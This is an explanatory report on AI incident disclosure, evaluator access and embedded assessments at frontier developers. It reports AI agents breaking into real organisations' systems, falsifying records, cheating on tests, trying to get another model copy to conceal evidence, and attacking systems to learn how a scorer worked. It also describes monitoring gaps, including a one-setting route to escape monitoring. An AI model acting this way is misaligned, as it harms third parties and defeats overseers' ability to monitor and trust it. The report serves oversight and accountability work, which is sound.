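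Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. He dated it to 18 July, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026), but the tabled documents date it to 19 June. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) gives 18 June, and the time difference with the United States probably explains the one-day gap between the two June dates.

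OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes this search, which covered 141,006 evaluation runs. In three incidents, Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but they did, and they broke into the systems of real organisations. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic contacted the three organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

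An incident can stay out of public view because the company hasn't discovered it or because the company hasn't disclosed it. The Medicare breach took 97 days to become public. OpenAI may not have known about it for the first 54 days, but it did know for the last 43. Anthropic took between 12 and 16 weeks to find the earliest of its first three breaches, then published six days later. A rule requiring companies to publish an incident on the day they discover it would have made the Medicare breach public six weeks earlier and Anthropic's less than one week earlier. Anthropic could have published earlier than that only if someone had read the transcripts sooner.

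Both companies found these older incidents only after someone else had gone public. Hugging Face's disclosure helped OpenAI connect the attack to its own agents. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic's search, and OpenAI's wider review turned up the Medicare breach. This is a good argument for disclosure, because companies can learn where to look from each other's reports. It is also a reason to suspect further incidents at developers that have not searched as hard, though nobody outside can say how many.

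Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". Anthropic's experience shows that disclosing quickly can lead to mistakes. Its first search missed some transcripts that also had internet access, so it missed the January breach. It had also described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, Anthropic concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. It now says it should not have made such strong claims so early.

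A company can avoid most of this conflict by reporting the facts separately from the explanation. Services Australia needed to know straight away that its portal had a vulnerability, but didn't need a theory of why the agent had behaved as it did.

We know about these cases only because somebody disclosed them. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, so the company deserves some credit for sending it. But OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and the public knows the details of only a few.

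### Why silence does not always give a company away

Economists have a well-known argument that companies will disclose everything even if no law requires it. Suppose each company's safety quality lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and any company can publish proof of its quality for free. If they all stay silent, outsiders will value each at the average, 0.5. Every company above 0.5 then gains by publishing. Once those companies have published, the silent ones average only 0.25, so every company above 0.25 gains by publishing too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain, and outsiders can safely treat silence as a sign of low quality.

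Voluntary disclosure stops short if disclosing is costly. Let *c* be the cost of disclosing and *t* the quality at which a company is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent. The silent companies lie between 0 and *t*, so outsiders value them at the average, *t*/2. A company at the threshold gets *t* − *c* if it discloses and *t*/2 if it does not. Setting these equal gives *t* = 2*c*.

If disclosure costs 0.1, companies below 0.2 stay silent. If it costs 0.3, the threshold rises to 0.6, so even some better-than-average companies stay silent. For example, a company at 0.55 would net 0.25 by disclosing, but outsiders would value it at 0.3 if it stayed silent. Once the cost reaches 0.5, no company gains by disclosing.

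Disclosure takes a frontier developer's staff time, and it can also inform rivals, lead to lawsuits and bring bad headlines. Publishing a whistleblowing policy has almost none of these drawbacks, but publishing every near miss could do the company considerable harm.

The argument also assumes that outsiders know the company has something to disclose. Suppose that disclosure is free again, but one company in four has never run the relevant test and has nothing to publish. Outsiders cannot distinguish these companies from those hiding a bad result. The threshold for disclosure is now one-third, and half of all companies are silent. A quarter of all companies have no evidence, and their quality averages one-half. Another quarter have evidence that their quality is below one-third, and they average one-sixth. Together the silent companies average one-third, so a company with a result just below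 that level does better by staying silent.

A company's silence about incidents may mean only that it doesn't know of any. Before July, for example, outsiders could learn nothing from Anthropic's silence about breaches, because Anthropic did not know about them either. Worse, a company that never searches its transcripts can truthfully report that it knows of no incidents, while one that searches carefully will probably find something embarrassing. Unless outsiders also ask how hard each company has looked, the less careful company will appear to have the better record.

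Unravelling fails completely when nobody can check a claim. Every company can say its quality is 1, so outsiders ignore these claims and value every company at 0.5. A developer that spends heavily to raise its real quality from 0.4 to 0.9 is still valued at 0.5, so it has less reason to spend the money.

Fear of exposure can deter false claims, but only if exposure is likely or the penalty is very large. Suppose the best company is worth 1, a false claim would raise a company's value by 0.3, and outsiders catch one false claim in ten. The penalty would then have to be about 3 to deter the lie. That is more than even the best company is worth, so losing its whole reputation would not be enough.

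A customer can rerun many capability tests on a model it has bought, so a company that exaggerates its scores risks being found out. The customer has no similar way to check a company's claim that it monitors its internal agents. This may partly explain why developers publish far more about what their models can do than about what happens inside the company. Even published test results are often hard to check. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, and such an overlap can inflate scores.

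### Which reasons for secrecy hold up

Brundage and colleagues rightly accept that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential. But good reasons for not publishing those details often don't justify withholding them from an auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement, or from a regulator that must protect what it receives.

Trade secrecy is the most familiar reason companies withhold information, since a developer that published its training methods would be giving them to its rivals. Yet companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also propose cooling-off periods between audit and industry jobs, because an auditor who knows one developer's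 methods would be valuable to another. With such limits, trade secrecy is rarely a good reason to shut an auditor out completely.

Trade secrecy is also a weak reason to withhold some information. A rival learns little, for example, from the date a company's staff began using a model internally. In 2024, AI21 Labs published figures for the computation, energy and carbon emissions involved in building its flagship model, but it disclosed none of these in 2025. The company may have had a new reason to withhold them, but its earlier openness suggests that such figures are not always dangerous to reveal.

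Security is a strong reason to withhold information, though often only temporarily. OpenAI reported a flaw in its package server to the server's developer, JFrog, on 6 July, helped JFrog check the fixes for the flaws it reported, and described the attacks in detail in August. Publishing before the fixes were ready could have helped criminals use the same flaws. But that danger also makes it more urgent to privately warn the organisations at risk, so it cannot justify OpenAI's delay in telling Services Australia. Details of how a company protects its model weights should probably stay out of public reports for much longer. Auditors and regulators could inspect the protections on site, which avoids creating more copies of those details for someone to steal.

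The risk of misuse is the best reason for withholding material from the public, and it sometimes applies to auditors too. Working instructions for a pathogen or a cyberattack are dangerous whoever holds them, and most auditors don't need them. Brundage and colleagues suggest having an AI system summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. That could help, but auditors should be careful with the results, because the reasoning in one of Anthropic's transcripts misled an AI monitor. Regulators can reasonably ask that a few specialists with suitable clearance see the original material.

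The risk of misuse may justify hiding a test's method, but rarely its result. Even some records of attacks can be published. Anthropic released the transcript in which its model uploaded a malicious package, although it considered that incident its most concerning.

Legal liability is a weaker reason for withholding information from the public, because withholding it protects the company from people it may have harmed. Still, a company's worry about liability is understandable. Albanese said an Australian inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack involved outside lawyers and experts retained to assist those lawyers, including the security company CrowdStrike. Such arrangements have ordinary uses, but they can also let a company claim that the experts' findings are legally privileged.

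A company risks more by reporting an incident to a regulator than to an auditor, because the regulator can punish it. If regulators accepted this as an excuse for not reporting, companies could withhold their worst incidents. But companies may search less carefully for incidents if regulators punish every one they report. One possible compromise is for regulators to be more lenient when a company reports promptly, while still holding it liable for the harm itself.

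Privacy justifies removing names and personal details from public reports. In its technical report, OpenAI calls one affected company "Organization 1". Anthropic initially held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had attacked. But the number, dates and severity of incidents usually don't identify anyone. OpenAI could publish a list of the dates and severity of the incidents behind its notices to more than 100 organisations, without naming them. The public would learn much more from that list than from the total. Auditors may need the names to ask the affected organisations whether the company's account is right.

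### What employees can reveal

Employees can tell outsiders what a company has chosen not to disclose, without waiting for the company to negotiate access. They can also tell their own leaders. At OpenAI, an internal team saw the message board in May, about six weeks before the leaders responsible for incidents failed to recognise its importance.

Employment terms can keep employees from raising safety concerns publicly. A confidentiality agreement protects particular information, such as a training method, but a non-disparagement agreement can silence true criticism that reveals no secrets. None of the five reasons for secrecy justifies using a non-disparagement agreement to stop a safety warning. The Future of Life Institute says that Meta, which enforced such an agreement, also suppressed dissent in other ways. Employees deciding whether to speak up will probably pay more attention to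 what happened to colleagues than to the written policy.

A whistleblowing policy should at least state which concerns it covers, who receives a report and how the company protects the person who makes it. The institute's company survey has 16 questions on these policies and only three on internal deployment. The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai. It also knew of no reported incidents there, but that is not very reassuring, since employees may have had nowhere to report a problem.

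There is little good evidence on whether these channels work. OpenAI and Anthropic attribute the discoveries of 2026 to security alerts, searches of old records and exchanges with the victim, not to whistleblowers. But if an employee had persuaded a manager to stop a dangerous run in time, there might have been no incident to report. To judge a channel, an outsider would need to know how many reports it received, how many led to a change and what later happened to the employees who filed them. Compliance staff and boards may have this information, and a company could publish totals without identifying anyone.

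Whistleblowing also depends on someone recognising a problem. The on-call staff who let the June evaluation continue had seen the message board and the network scanning. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they were hiding anything; they seem to have misjudged how serious the activity was. Clear rules on which events staff must escalate would probably have helped more than a hotline. OpenAI now says it is developing triggers based on severity, so that automated alerts and employees' concerns reach the right teams.

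An employee who reports a serious problem risks their career and perhaps a lawsuit, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Legal protection, such as California's for some AI employees, reduces that risk but does not remove it. A company can reduce it further by giving employees permission in advance to share information. For an investigation of its four breaches, Anthropic agreed to let its employees share confidential information with METR, initially for eight weeks. Employees covered by such an agreement can answer an outsider's questions without breaking their contracts, but only about the subjects and for the period the company has accepted.

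## What outside evaluators are allowed to see

In a third-party evaluation, an organisation outside an AI company tests the company's model or reviews its claims. Anyone can test a released model by opening an account, but evaluators need the company's permission for almost anything else, such as testing an unreleased model, reading internal documents or interviewing staff. The terms of access affect both what evaluators can find out and what they can tell the public.

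### What each kind of access can test

| Access | A claim it helps to test | What the evaluator still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | The released model refuses dangerous requests | What the model could do without its safeguards |
| A version without safeguards | The model lacks a dangerous ability | Whether the model is underperforming on purpose |
| Raw reasoning | The model did its best and did not cheat | Whether the model has learned to hide its aims |
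| Model internals | Further training does not bring out the ability | How staff use the model inside the company |
| Documents and records | The company ran the tests it describes | Whether the records are complete |
| Staff and internal systems | Daily practice matches the written policy | Anything outside the agreed scope |

Testing the public product is a poor way to find the limits of a model's abilities. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that safeguards can hide what a model is able to do, and that usage limits can stop evaluators from running enough tests.

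The number of tests matters most when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who runs 500 attempts has only a 39 per cent chance of seeing it. An evaluator who sees no failures in *n* attempts can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

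For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR received both the final model and a "railfree" version without safeguards. Such a version is useful to evaluators because a thief or a determined user may get past the safeguards. METR also received the model's raw reasoning, the text a model writes as it works through a problem, before the company summarises or filters it.

Raw reasoning helps evaluators distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that isn't trying. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also caught many cases of cheating.

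An evaluator can catch a model cheating and still not know how capable it is. METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model often exploited bugs in the tests or used forbidden shortcuts. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these figures robust. It relied partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

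With "black-box" access, evaluators can only query a model and read its output. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. With these, an evaluator can sometimes find the probability of a rare answer without waiting for the model to produce it. White-box access covers all the internals and lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further) to see whether a hidden ability emerges.

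Evaluators can have extensive access to a model but almost no information about how its developer uses or tests it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations, of which METR did 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so anyone with enough computing power can study the internals of its models without asking. But they can't see how DeepSeek uses those models or what its own tests found.

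OpenAI told METR about internal incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol had misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared these incidents. But if a later model appears to misbehave less, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators cannot tell which by testing the model before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

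### Two ways to grade access

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can meet their duties under EU law. It requires companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, is similarly open-ended, requiring technical access "sufficient" to assess whatever the evaluator is studying.

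Charnock and colleagues try to make this more precise with three access levels:

- At AL1, evaluators can query the model and receive minimal information about it. This might suit a minor update or a model that poses little risk.
- At AL2, they also get limited access to internals and substantial information, such as details of the company's own tests. This might suit a model with a significant jump in capabilities.
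- At AL3, they get full access to internals and comprehensive information. This might suit a model that represents a step change, or one whose release depends on the results.

Under the Code, appropriate access may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues interpret these phrases as AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively. Their interpretation labels the least access "best practice", which could make a company that offers very little look better than it is.

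Choosing the right access level in advance is also hard, because a developer would first have to judge how much more capable its new model is, and a jump in capability might not show until outsiders examine the model closely. Developers could avoid this problem by starting every major model at AL2 and reducing access only for updates that evaluators agree are minor.

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues measure how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-1 matches the industry's best practice as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At that level, auditors must see more non-public information,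 rely less on the company's word and look more broadly at risks across the company.

At the higher levels, auditors make fewer assumptions and examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. At AAL-4, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is yet technically or organisationally feasible. AAL-4 is so demanding because a dishonest company could hand over a weaker model or leave out an embarrassing log, and the auditor would need to be able to detect this.

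The same evaluation can rate very differently on the two scales. An evaluator with AL3 access to one model might learn a great deal about it but nothing about a more capable model that staff use internally. The evaluation would have a high access level but provide little assurance about the company.

### How METR assessed four companies at once

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR tried to assess companies instead of individual releases. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

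Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. Each also provided non-public information, partly through a questionnaire, about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how quickly capabilities were improving. METR then wrote a private report for each company and a public report. The companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

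METR examined whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It considered their means (what they could do), motive (whether they might try it) and opportunity (whether safeguards would stop them). To test means, METR used four of its own benchmarks, two others and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure (*Progress Report*, 2026).

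To assess agents' motives, METR looked at real incidents, some of which the companies had reported to it privately, and put little weight on benchmarks and staged demonstrations of misalignment. Agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or excessive actions to finish them or to appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It also found that real monitoring systems caught many harmful actions but varied in quality.

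METR concluded that agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. This is more useful than what most model evaluations can conclude, because it covers the period before release and accounts for safeguards. METR could not have reached this conclusion with access to public products alone.

Still, METR had to take some important evidence on trust. For example, the companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training would make the reasoning a less reliable guide to what the models were doing. An evaluator can't confirm the companies' statement by questioning the finished model and would need to inspect the training records. METR also relied on the companies to report incidents, so it could not count any that they had missed or left out.

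The companies also kept some control over what the public learned. Each could remove or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR noted this explicitly only if it thought the removal was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. Any company could also withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers cannot tell whether more than four companies took part at the start.

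The findings were already becoming outdated when METR published the report on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment ended. METR expected agents' ability to sustain a rogue deployment to grow substantially within months. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which their findings hold, and that findings expire automatically when those conditions change. For instance, a finding about a company's most capable internal model could expire when staff start using a more capable one.

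### What non-public evidence has changed

Evaluators have used deeper access to find mistakes in companies' published accounts, which is the best argument for granting it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy to be informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. On the crucial question, Anthropic reported that no participant thought the model, with modest improvements to the tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

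Anthropic gave METR the survey questions, some internal monitoring results and an internal review of the report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the lowest answer staff could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Someone who put the chance at 1 per cent would therefore have given the same answer as someone who put it at 49 per cent. Even if all 16 had chosen "unlikely", their average estimate could have been almost 50 per cent.

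Five participants had initially given a higher answer, and Anthropic had contacted them to clarify. METR learned from its correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five never directly said the model fell short of the threshold, though Anthropic had counted that person as a no. METR also thought the survey's title and wording might have nudged staff towards answers that made the model look less capable.

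METR also objected more broadly that, although Anthropic had argued that the model could not fully automate AI research, an AI system that ran every experiment while humans chose the direction could still speed up progress dramatically. METR concluded that the evidence in the report was inadequate, but agreed that the risk was very low because its own tests and months of public use had given no sign that the model could automate a major field of research.

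This distinction between a conclusion and the evidence for it matters for future models. If Anthropic had used the same survey for a much more capable model, it would not have had months of reassuring public use to draw on before release. Readers could not have discovered the missing answer from the original report.

Evaluators' access to raw reasoning also changed the explanation of the Hugging Face attack. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days and describes the agents' goal as stealing test solutions. That is a natural interpretation of a log of those actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reaches a different interpretation, based on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' reasoning.

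In the test, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", data that proved it had succeeded. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents soon worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks, so they had little need to steal answers. But they believed that the automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting a flag the wrong way, a check that OpenAI had not implemented. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

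The difference affects what a developer should fix. Better protection for the answer keys would have done little to stop agents that already had the answers, but removing impossible tasks might have made them less likely to cheat. METR's explanation is not certain, because a model's written reasoning can be misleading, but it accounts for more of what the agents did.

Agents had researched ways to falsify their records, and METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small in scale. Some messages and activity were also missing from the data. Even an honest company that shares everything it has can therefore give evaluators an inaccurate record.

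In a third case, access let METR correct an impression of how quickly AI was progressing. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied data on Anthropic's training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that the data covered three models that Anthropic finished training between July and October but had not released. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

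Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's estimate was higher because it included the newer, unreleased models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

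Talking to staff was less informative than one might expect. In informal polls, employees estimated that Anthropic's latest model made them up to 12 times faster. Infobae notes that METR treated this as very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and the company as a whole does not speed up as much as individuals do. Evaluators need enough independence to discount what insiders tell them, even when the insiders are sincere.

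### Deadlines and publication rights

Charnock and colleagues found that outside evaluators generally get days rather than weeks to test a model, though some assessments run for more than 20 working days. They report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. With more time, evaluators can design tests for the particular model, fix faulty tests and repeat surprising results. But the developer has to assign staff to help them and may have to delay a release.

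In the Hugging Face investigation, outside evaluators received more complete data because they were given extra days. OpenAI initially planned for two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to spend two days at its offices at the end of July. They had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data, so the company invited them back for two days in early August. After they reported that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them again in mid-August and provided a fuller set of transcripts.

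That made six days in all. Even if all three had spent every day only reading, each would have had to read about 70 very long transcripts a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope, which excluded the later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure and the company's plans to prevent another compromise. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

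METR's published accounts show that the companies' rights over publication varied considerably:

| Evaluation | Time | The company's rights over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | One month | Could remove its own non-public information or withdraw silently, but not block the report |
| Anthropic's February risk report | About seven weeks | Could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review |
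| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Could review the post and withhold approval |
| Hugging Face attack | Six days on site | Could remove non-public information, except the general scope and terms |
| Anthropic's rate of progress | About 11 weeks | Could remove non-public information |

Outsiders can sometimes see when a company has used a veto, even though it looks like the harshest of these terms. Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that it was reviewing the February report, so people would have noticed if no review had appeared. A company that quietly left the Frontier Risk Report would have attracted no attention. In this respect, the veto may have protected the public better than the silent exit. METR says it wants future companies to be allowed only to redact, and Anthropic made no redactions in this case.

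METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

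Redactions can leave readers with a conclusion and little way to check it. METR's private report on the Hugging Face attack contained more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 of them. METR paraphrased some of the others, so the public lost relatively little. In the study of Anthropic's progress, however, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

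Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable argument against publishing them, but a second evaluator could examine them under the same confidentiality terms and tell the public whether METR had interpreted them well. This would be particularly valuable because METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret the data.

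METR opens some reports by stating whether the company removed anything important. This is much better for readers than an unexplained gap, although it relies on METR's judgement of what is important. Anthropic shared drafts both with and without redactions for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which set an early precedent for such reviews. An evaluator who has seen both versions can at least say whether the missing passages would change a reader's mind.

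METR depends on companies for access more than for money. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, although it used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits in the Hugging Face investigation. It raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, but donors can't give it unreleased models. A reader commenting on METR's summary wrote, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with companies affected the Frontier Risk Report. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and challenged relatively few redactions.

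This doesn't mean that METR's conclusions are wrong, and its willingness to describe these pressures is a good sign. But readers should probably give more weight to the criticisms METR makes than to the absence of criticism. A company is unlikely to have pushed METR into criticising it, whereas a missing criticism could reflect good conduct, a redaction or tact.

Companies also have legitimate security concerns. An evaluator who sees a model's log-probabilities may be able to work out details of its design. Hackers also target evaluators. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information in either case. Charnock and colleagues suggest precautions such as temporary accounts and software that lets evaluators study a model's internals without obtaining its weights. These would take some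 of a developer's staff time, but they address the security concerns better than limiting evaluators to a few days.

### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Companies have responded to some of METR's requests and criticisms. OpenAI provided more data on the Hugging Face attack each time the investigators reported a gap. After criticising Anthropic's February risk report, METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey count and to specify that the question concerned only "modest" improvements in tools. These corrections are worthwhile, but they change the description of the evidence without strengthening it. METR prepared a second version of its review that accounted for them and still found the evidence inadequate.

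Anthropic may have taken the larger criticism more seriously later in the year. In May, METR recommended that the company report more direct measures of AI progress, and by August Anthropic was giving METR roughly that kind of data. McCandlish says the work began earlier in 2026 because Anthropic expected progress to keep accelerating, so the review may not have been the cause. METR also thought Anthropic's public August report still understated the acceleration, three months after METR warned that the company's argument overlooked it.

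None of these cases shows what a developer would do if an outside evaluator concluded that a model was too dangerous to release. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating for Opus 4.6 in both March and May, and it did not think GPT-5.6 Sol had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, so the companies could accept its evaluations without giving up a product. The published terms would not have required them to delay a release if METR had disagreed.

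## Evaluators placed inside the companies

When evaluators test a model from outside, the developer chooses what to send them. In an embedded assessment, they work inside the company, where they can test the safeguards it uses and ask for more information when an answer doesn't make sense.

### What evaluators can find from inside

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The system covered only traffic that it recognised as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An agent could escape monitoring by changing a single setting so that its traffic appeared to come from somewhere else.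 METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found that the system missed every call to a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts. Anthropic fixed that bug within 24 hours.

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. They also found a potential way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators have not verified the fixes.

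Companies' own figures can hide such gaps. OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1 per cent of traffic. But the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. The figure may have been accurate for the activity it covered while leaving out some of the company's most dangerous activity.

Monitoring prevents harm only if it covers the action, recognises it as harmful and alerts a reviewer in time. Suppose a hypothetical company monitors 95 per cent of harmful actions, its monitors flag 80 per cent of those, and reviewers see 90 per cent of the flags in time. If these rates are independent, the company stops only 68 per cent of harmful actions (0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9). METR's published account of the Anthropic exercise covers the first two steps but does not mention any test of the third.

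Embedded evaluators can examine a model while it is still in training. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, the rate at which it wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2 per cent to over 20 per cent. A model may later stop writing such thoughts down but keep the tendency behind them, so an evaluator who receives only the finished model could miss a problem that was visible in earlier versions.

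### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that developers and evaluators should settle before an assessment begins. On scope, they recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. For example, evaluators could instruct a capable model to try to escape from one of the company's sandboxes (sealed computing environments), then measure how long it takes anyone to notice.

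Evaluators would get the same access as employees who do similar risk assessments. They could test live systems, interview staff and read internal records, and the company would have to give a specific reason for refusing any request. Using all three sources matters because each can expose errors in the others. For example, staff may know about an undocumented workaround, or logs may show that a safeguard works less well than staff believe.

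The paper recommends that assessments run continuously, because companies change their models and monitoring too often for a three-week review to stay accurate. The drawback is that evaluators may grow close to the people they assess, though having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings would help. Where a permanent presence isn't yet possible, the paper recommends reviews that last until the evaluators have completed an agreed set of tests, since a fixed deadline discourages them from following up on surprises.

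Timing then matters mainly for deciding when to look more closely. A serious incident or a change in what agents are allowed to do could trigger a targeted investigation. Charnock and colleagues see value in unannounced checks, which make it harder for a company to prepare a flattering picture, but worry about the time needed to vet visitors and arrange equipment. Evaluators who already have desks and company laptops should largely avoid that delay.

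The terms of engagement should protect both sides. A company could promise not to sue evaluators for good-faith testing within the agreed scope, and evaluators could agree to work only on company devices and take no copies away. Evaluators should also disclose conflicts of interest and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

The paper recommends publishing a detailed report at least every three months. The evaluators would have the final say over its contents, apart from narrow redactions, and would state whether those redactions affected their conclusions. The company would publish a plan for acting on the recommendations and explain why it rejected any. The paper also discusses exit clauses that would let a company block publication. These might persuade reluctant companies to take part, but they would suppress the reports the public most needs to read.

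A named senior employee would be accountable for responding to the evaluators' findings, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body. The paper proposes eventually adding a government body as a last resort. It does not specify which findings are serious enough to escalate, although the company and the evaluators are most likely to disagree about this when a finding threatens a release.

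### What the companies promised and what they agreed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting an external review team with "ongoing access", desks in its offices, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk assessors. He said such evaluators were key to verifying that developers follow their stated safety practices. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access".

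Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with alignment colleagues.

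METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest and is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier would receive more information than SecureBio and could publish without approval. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, which is Accenture's AI business, and was in talks with Hugging Face.

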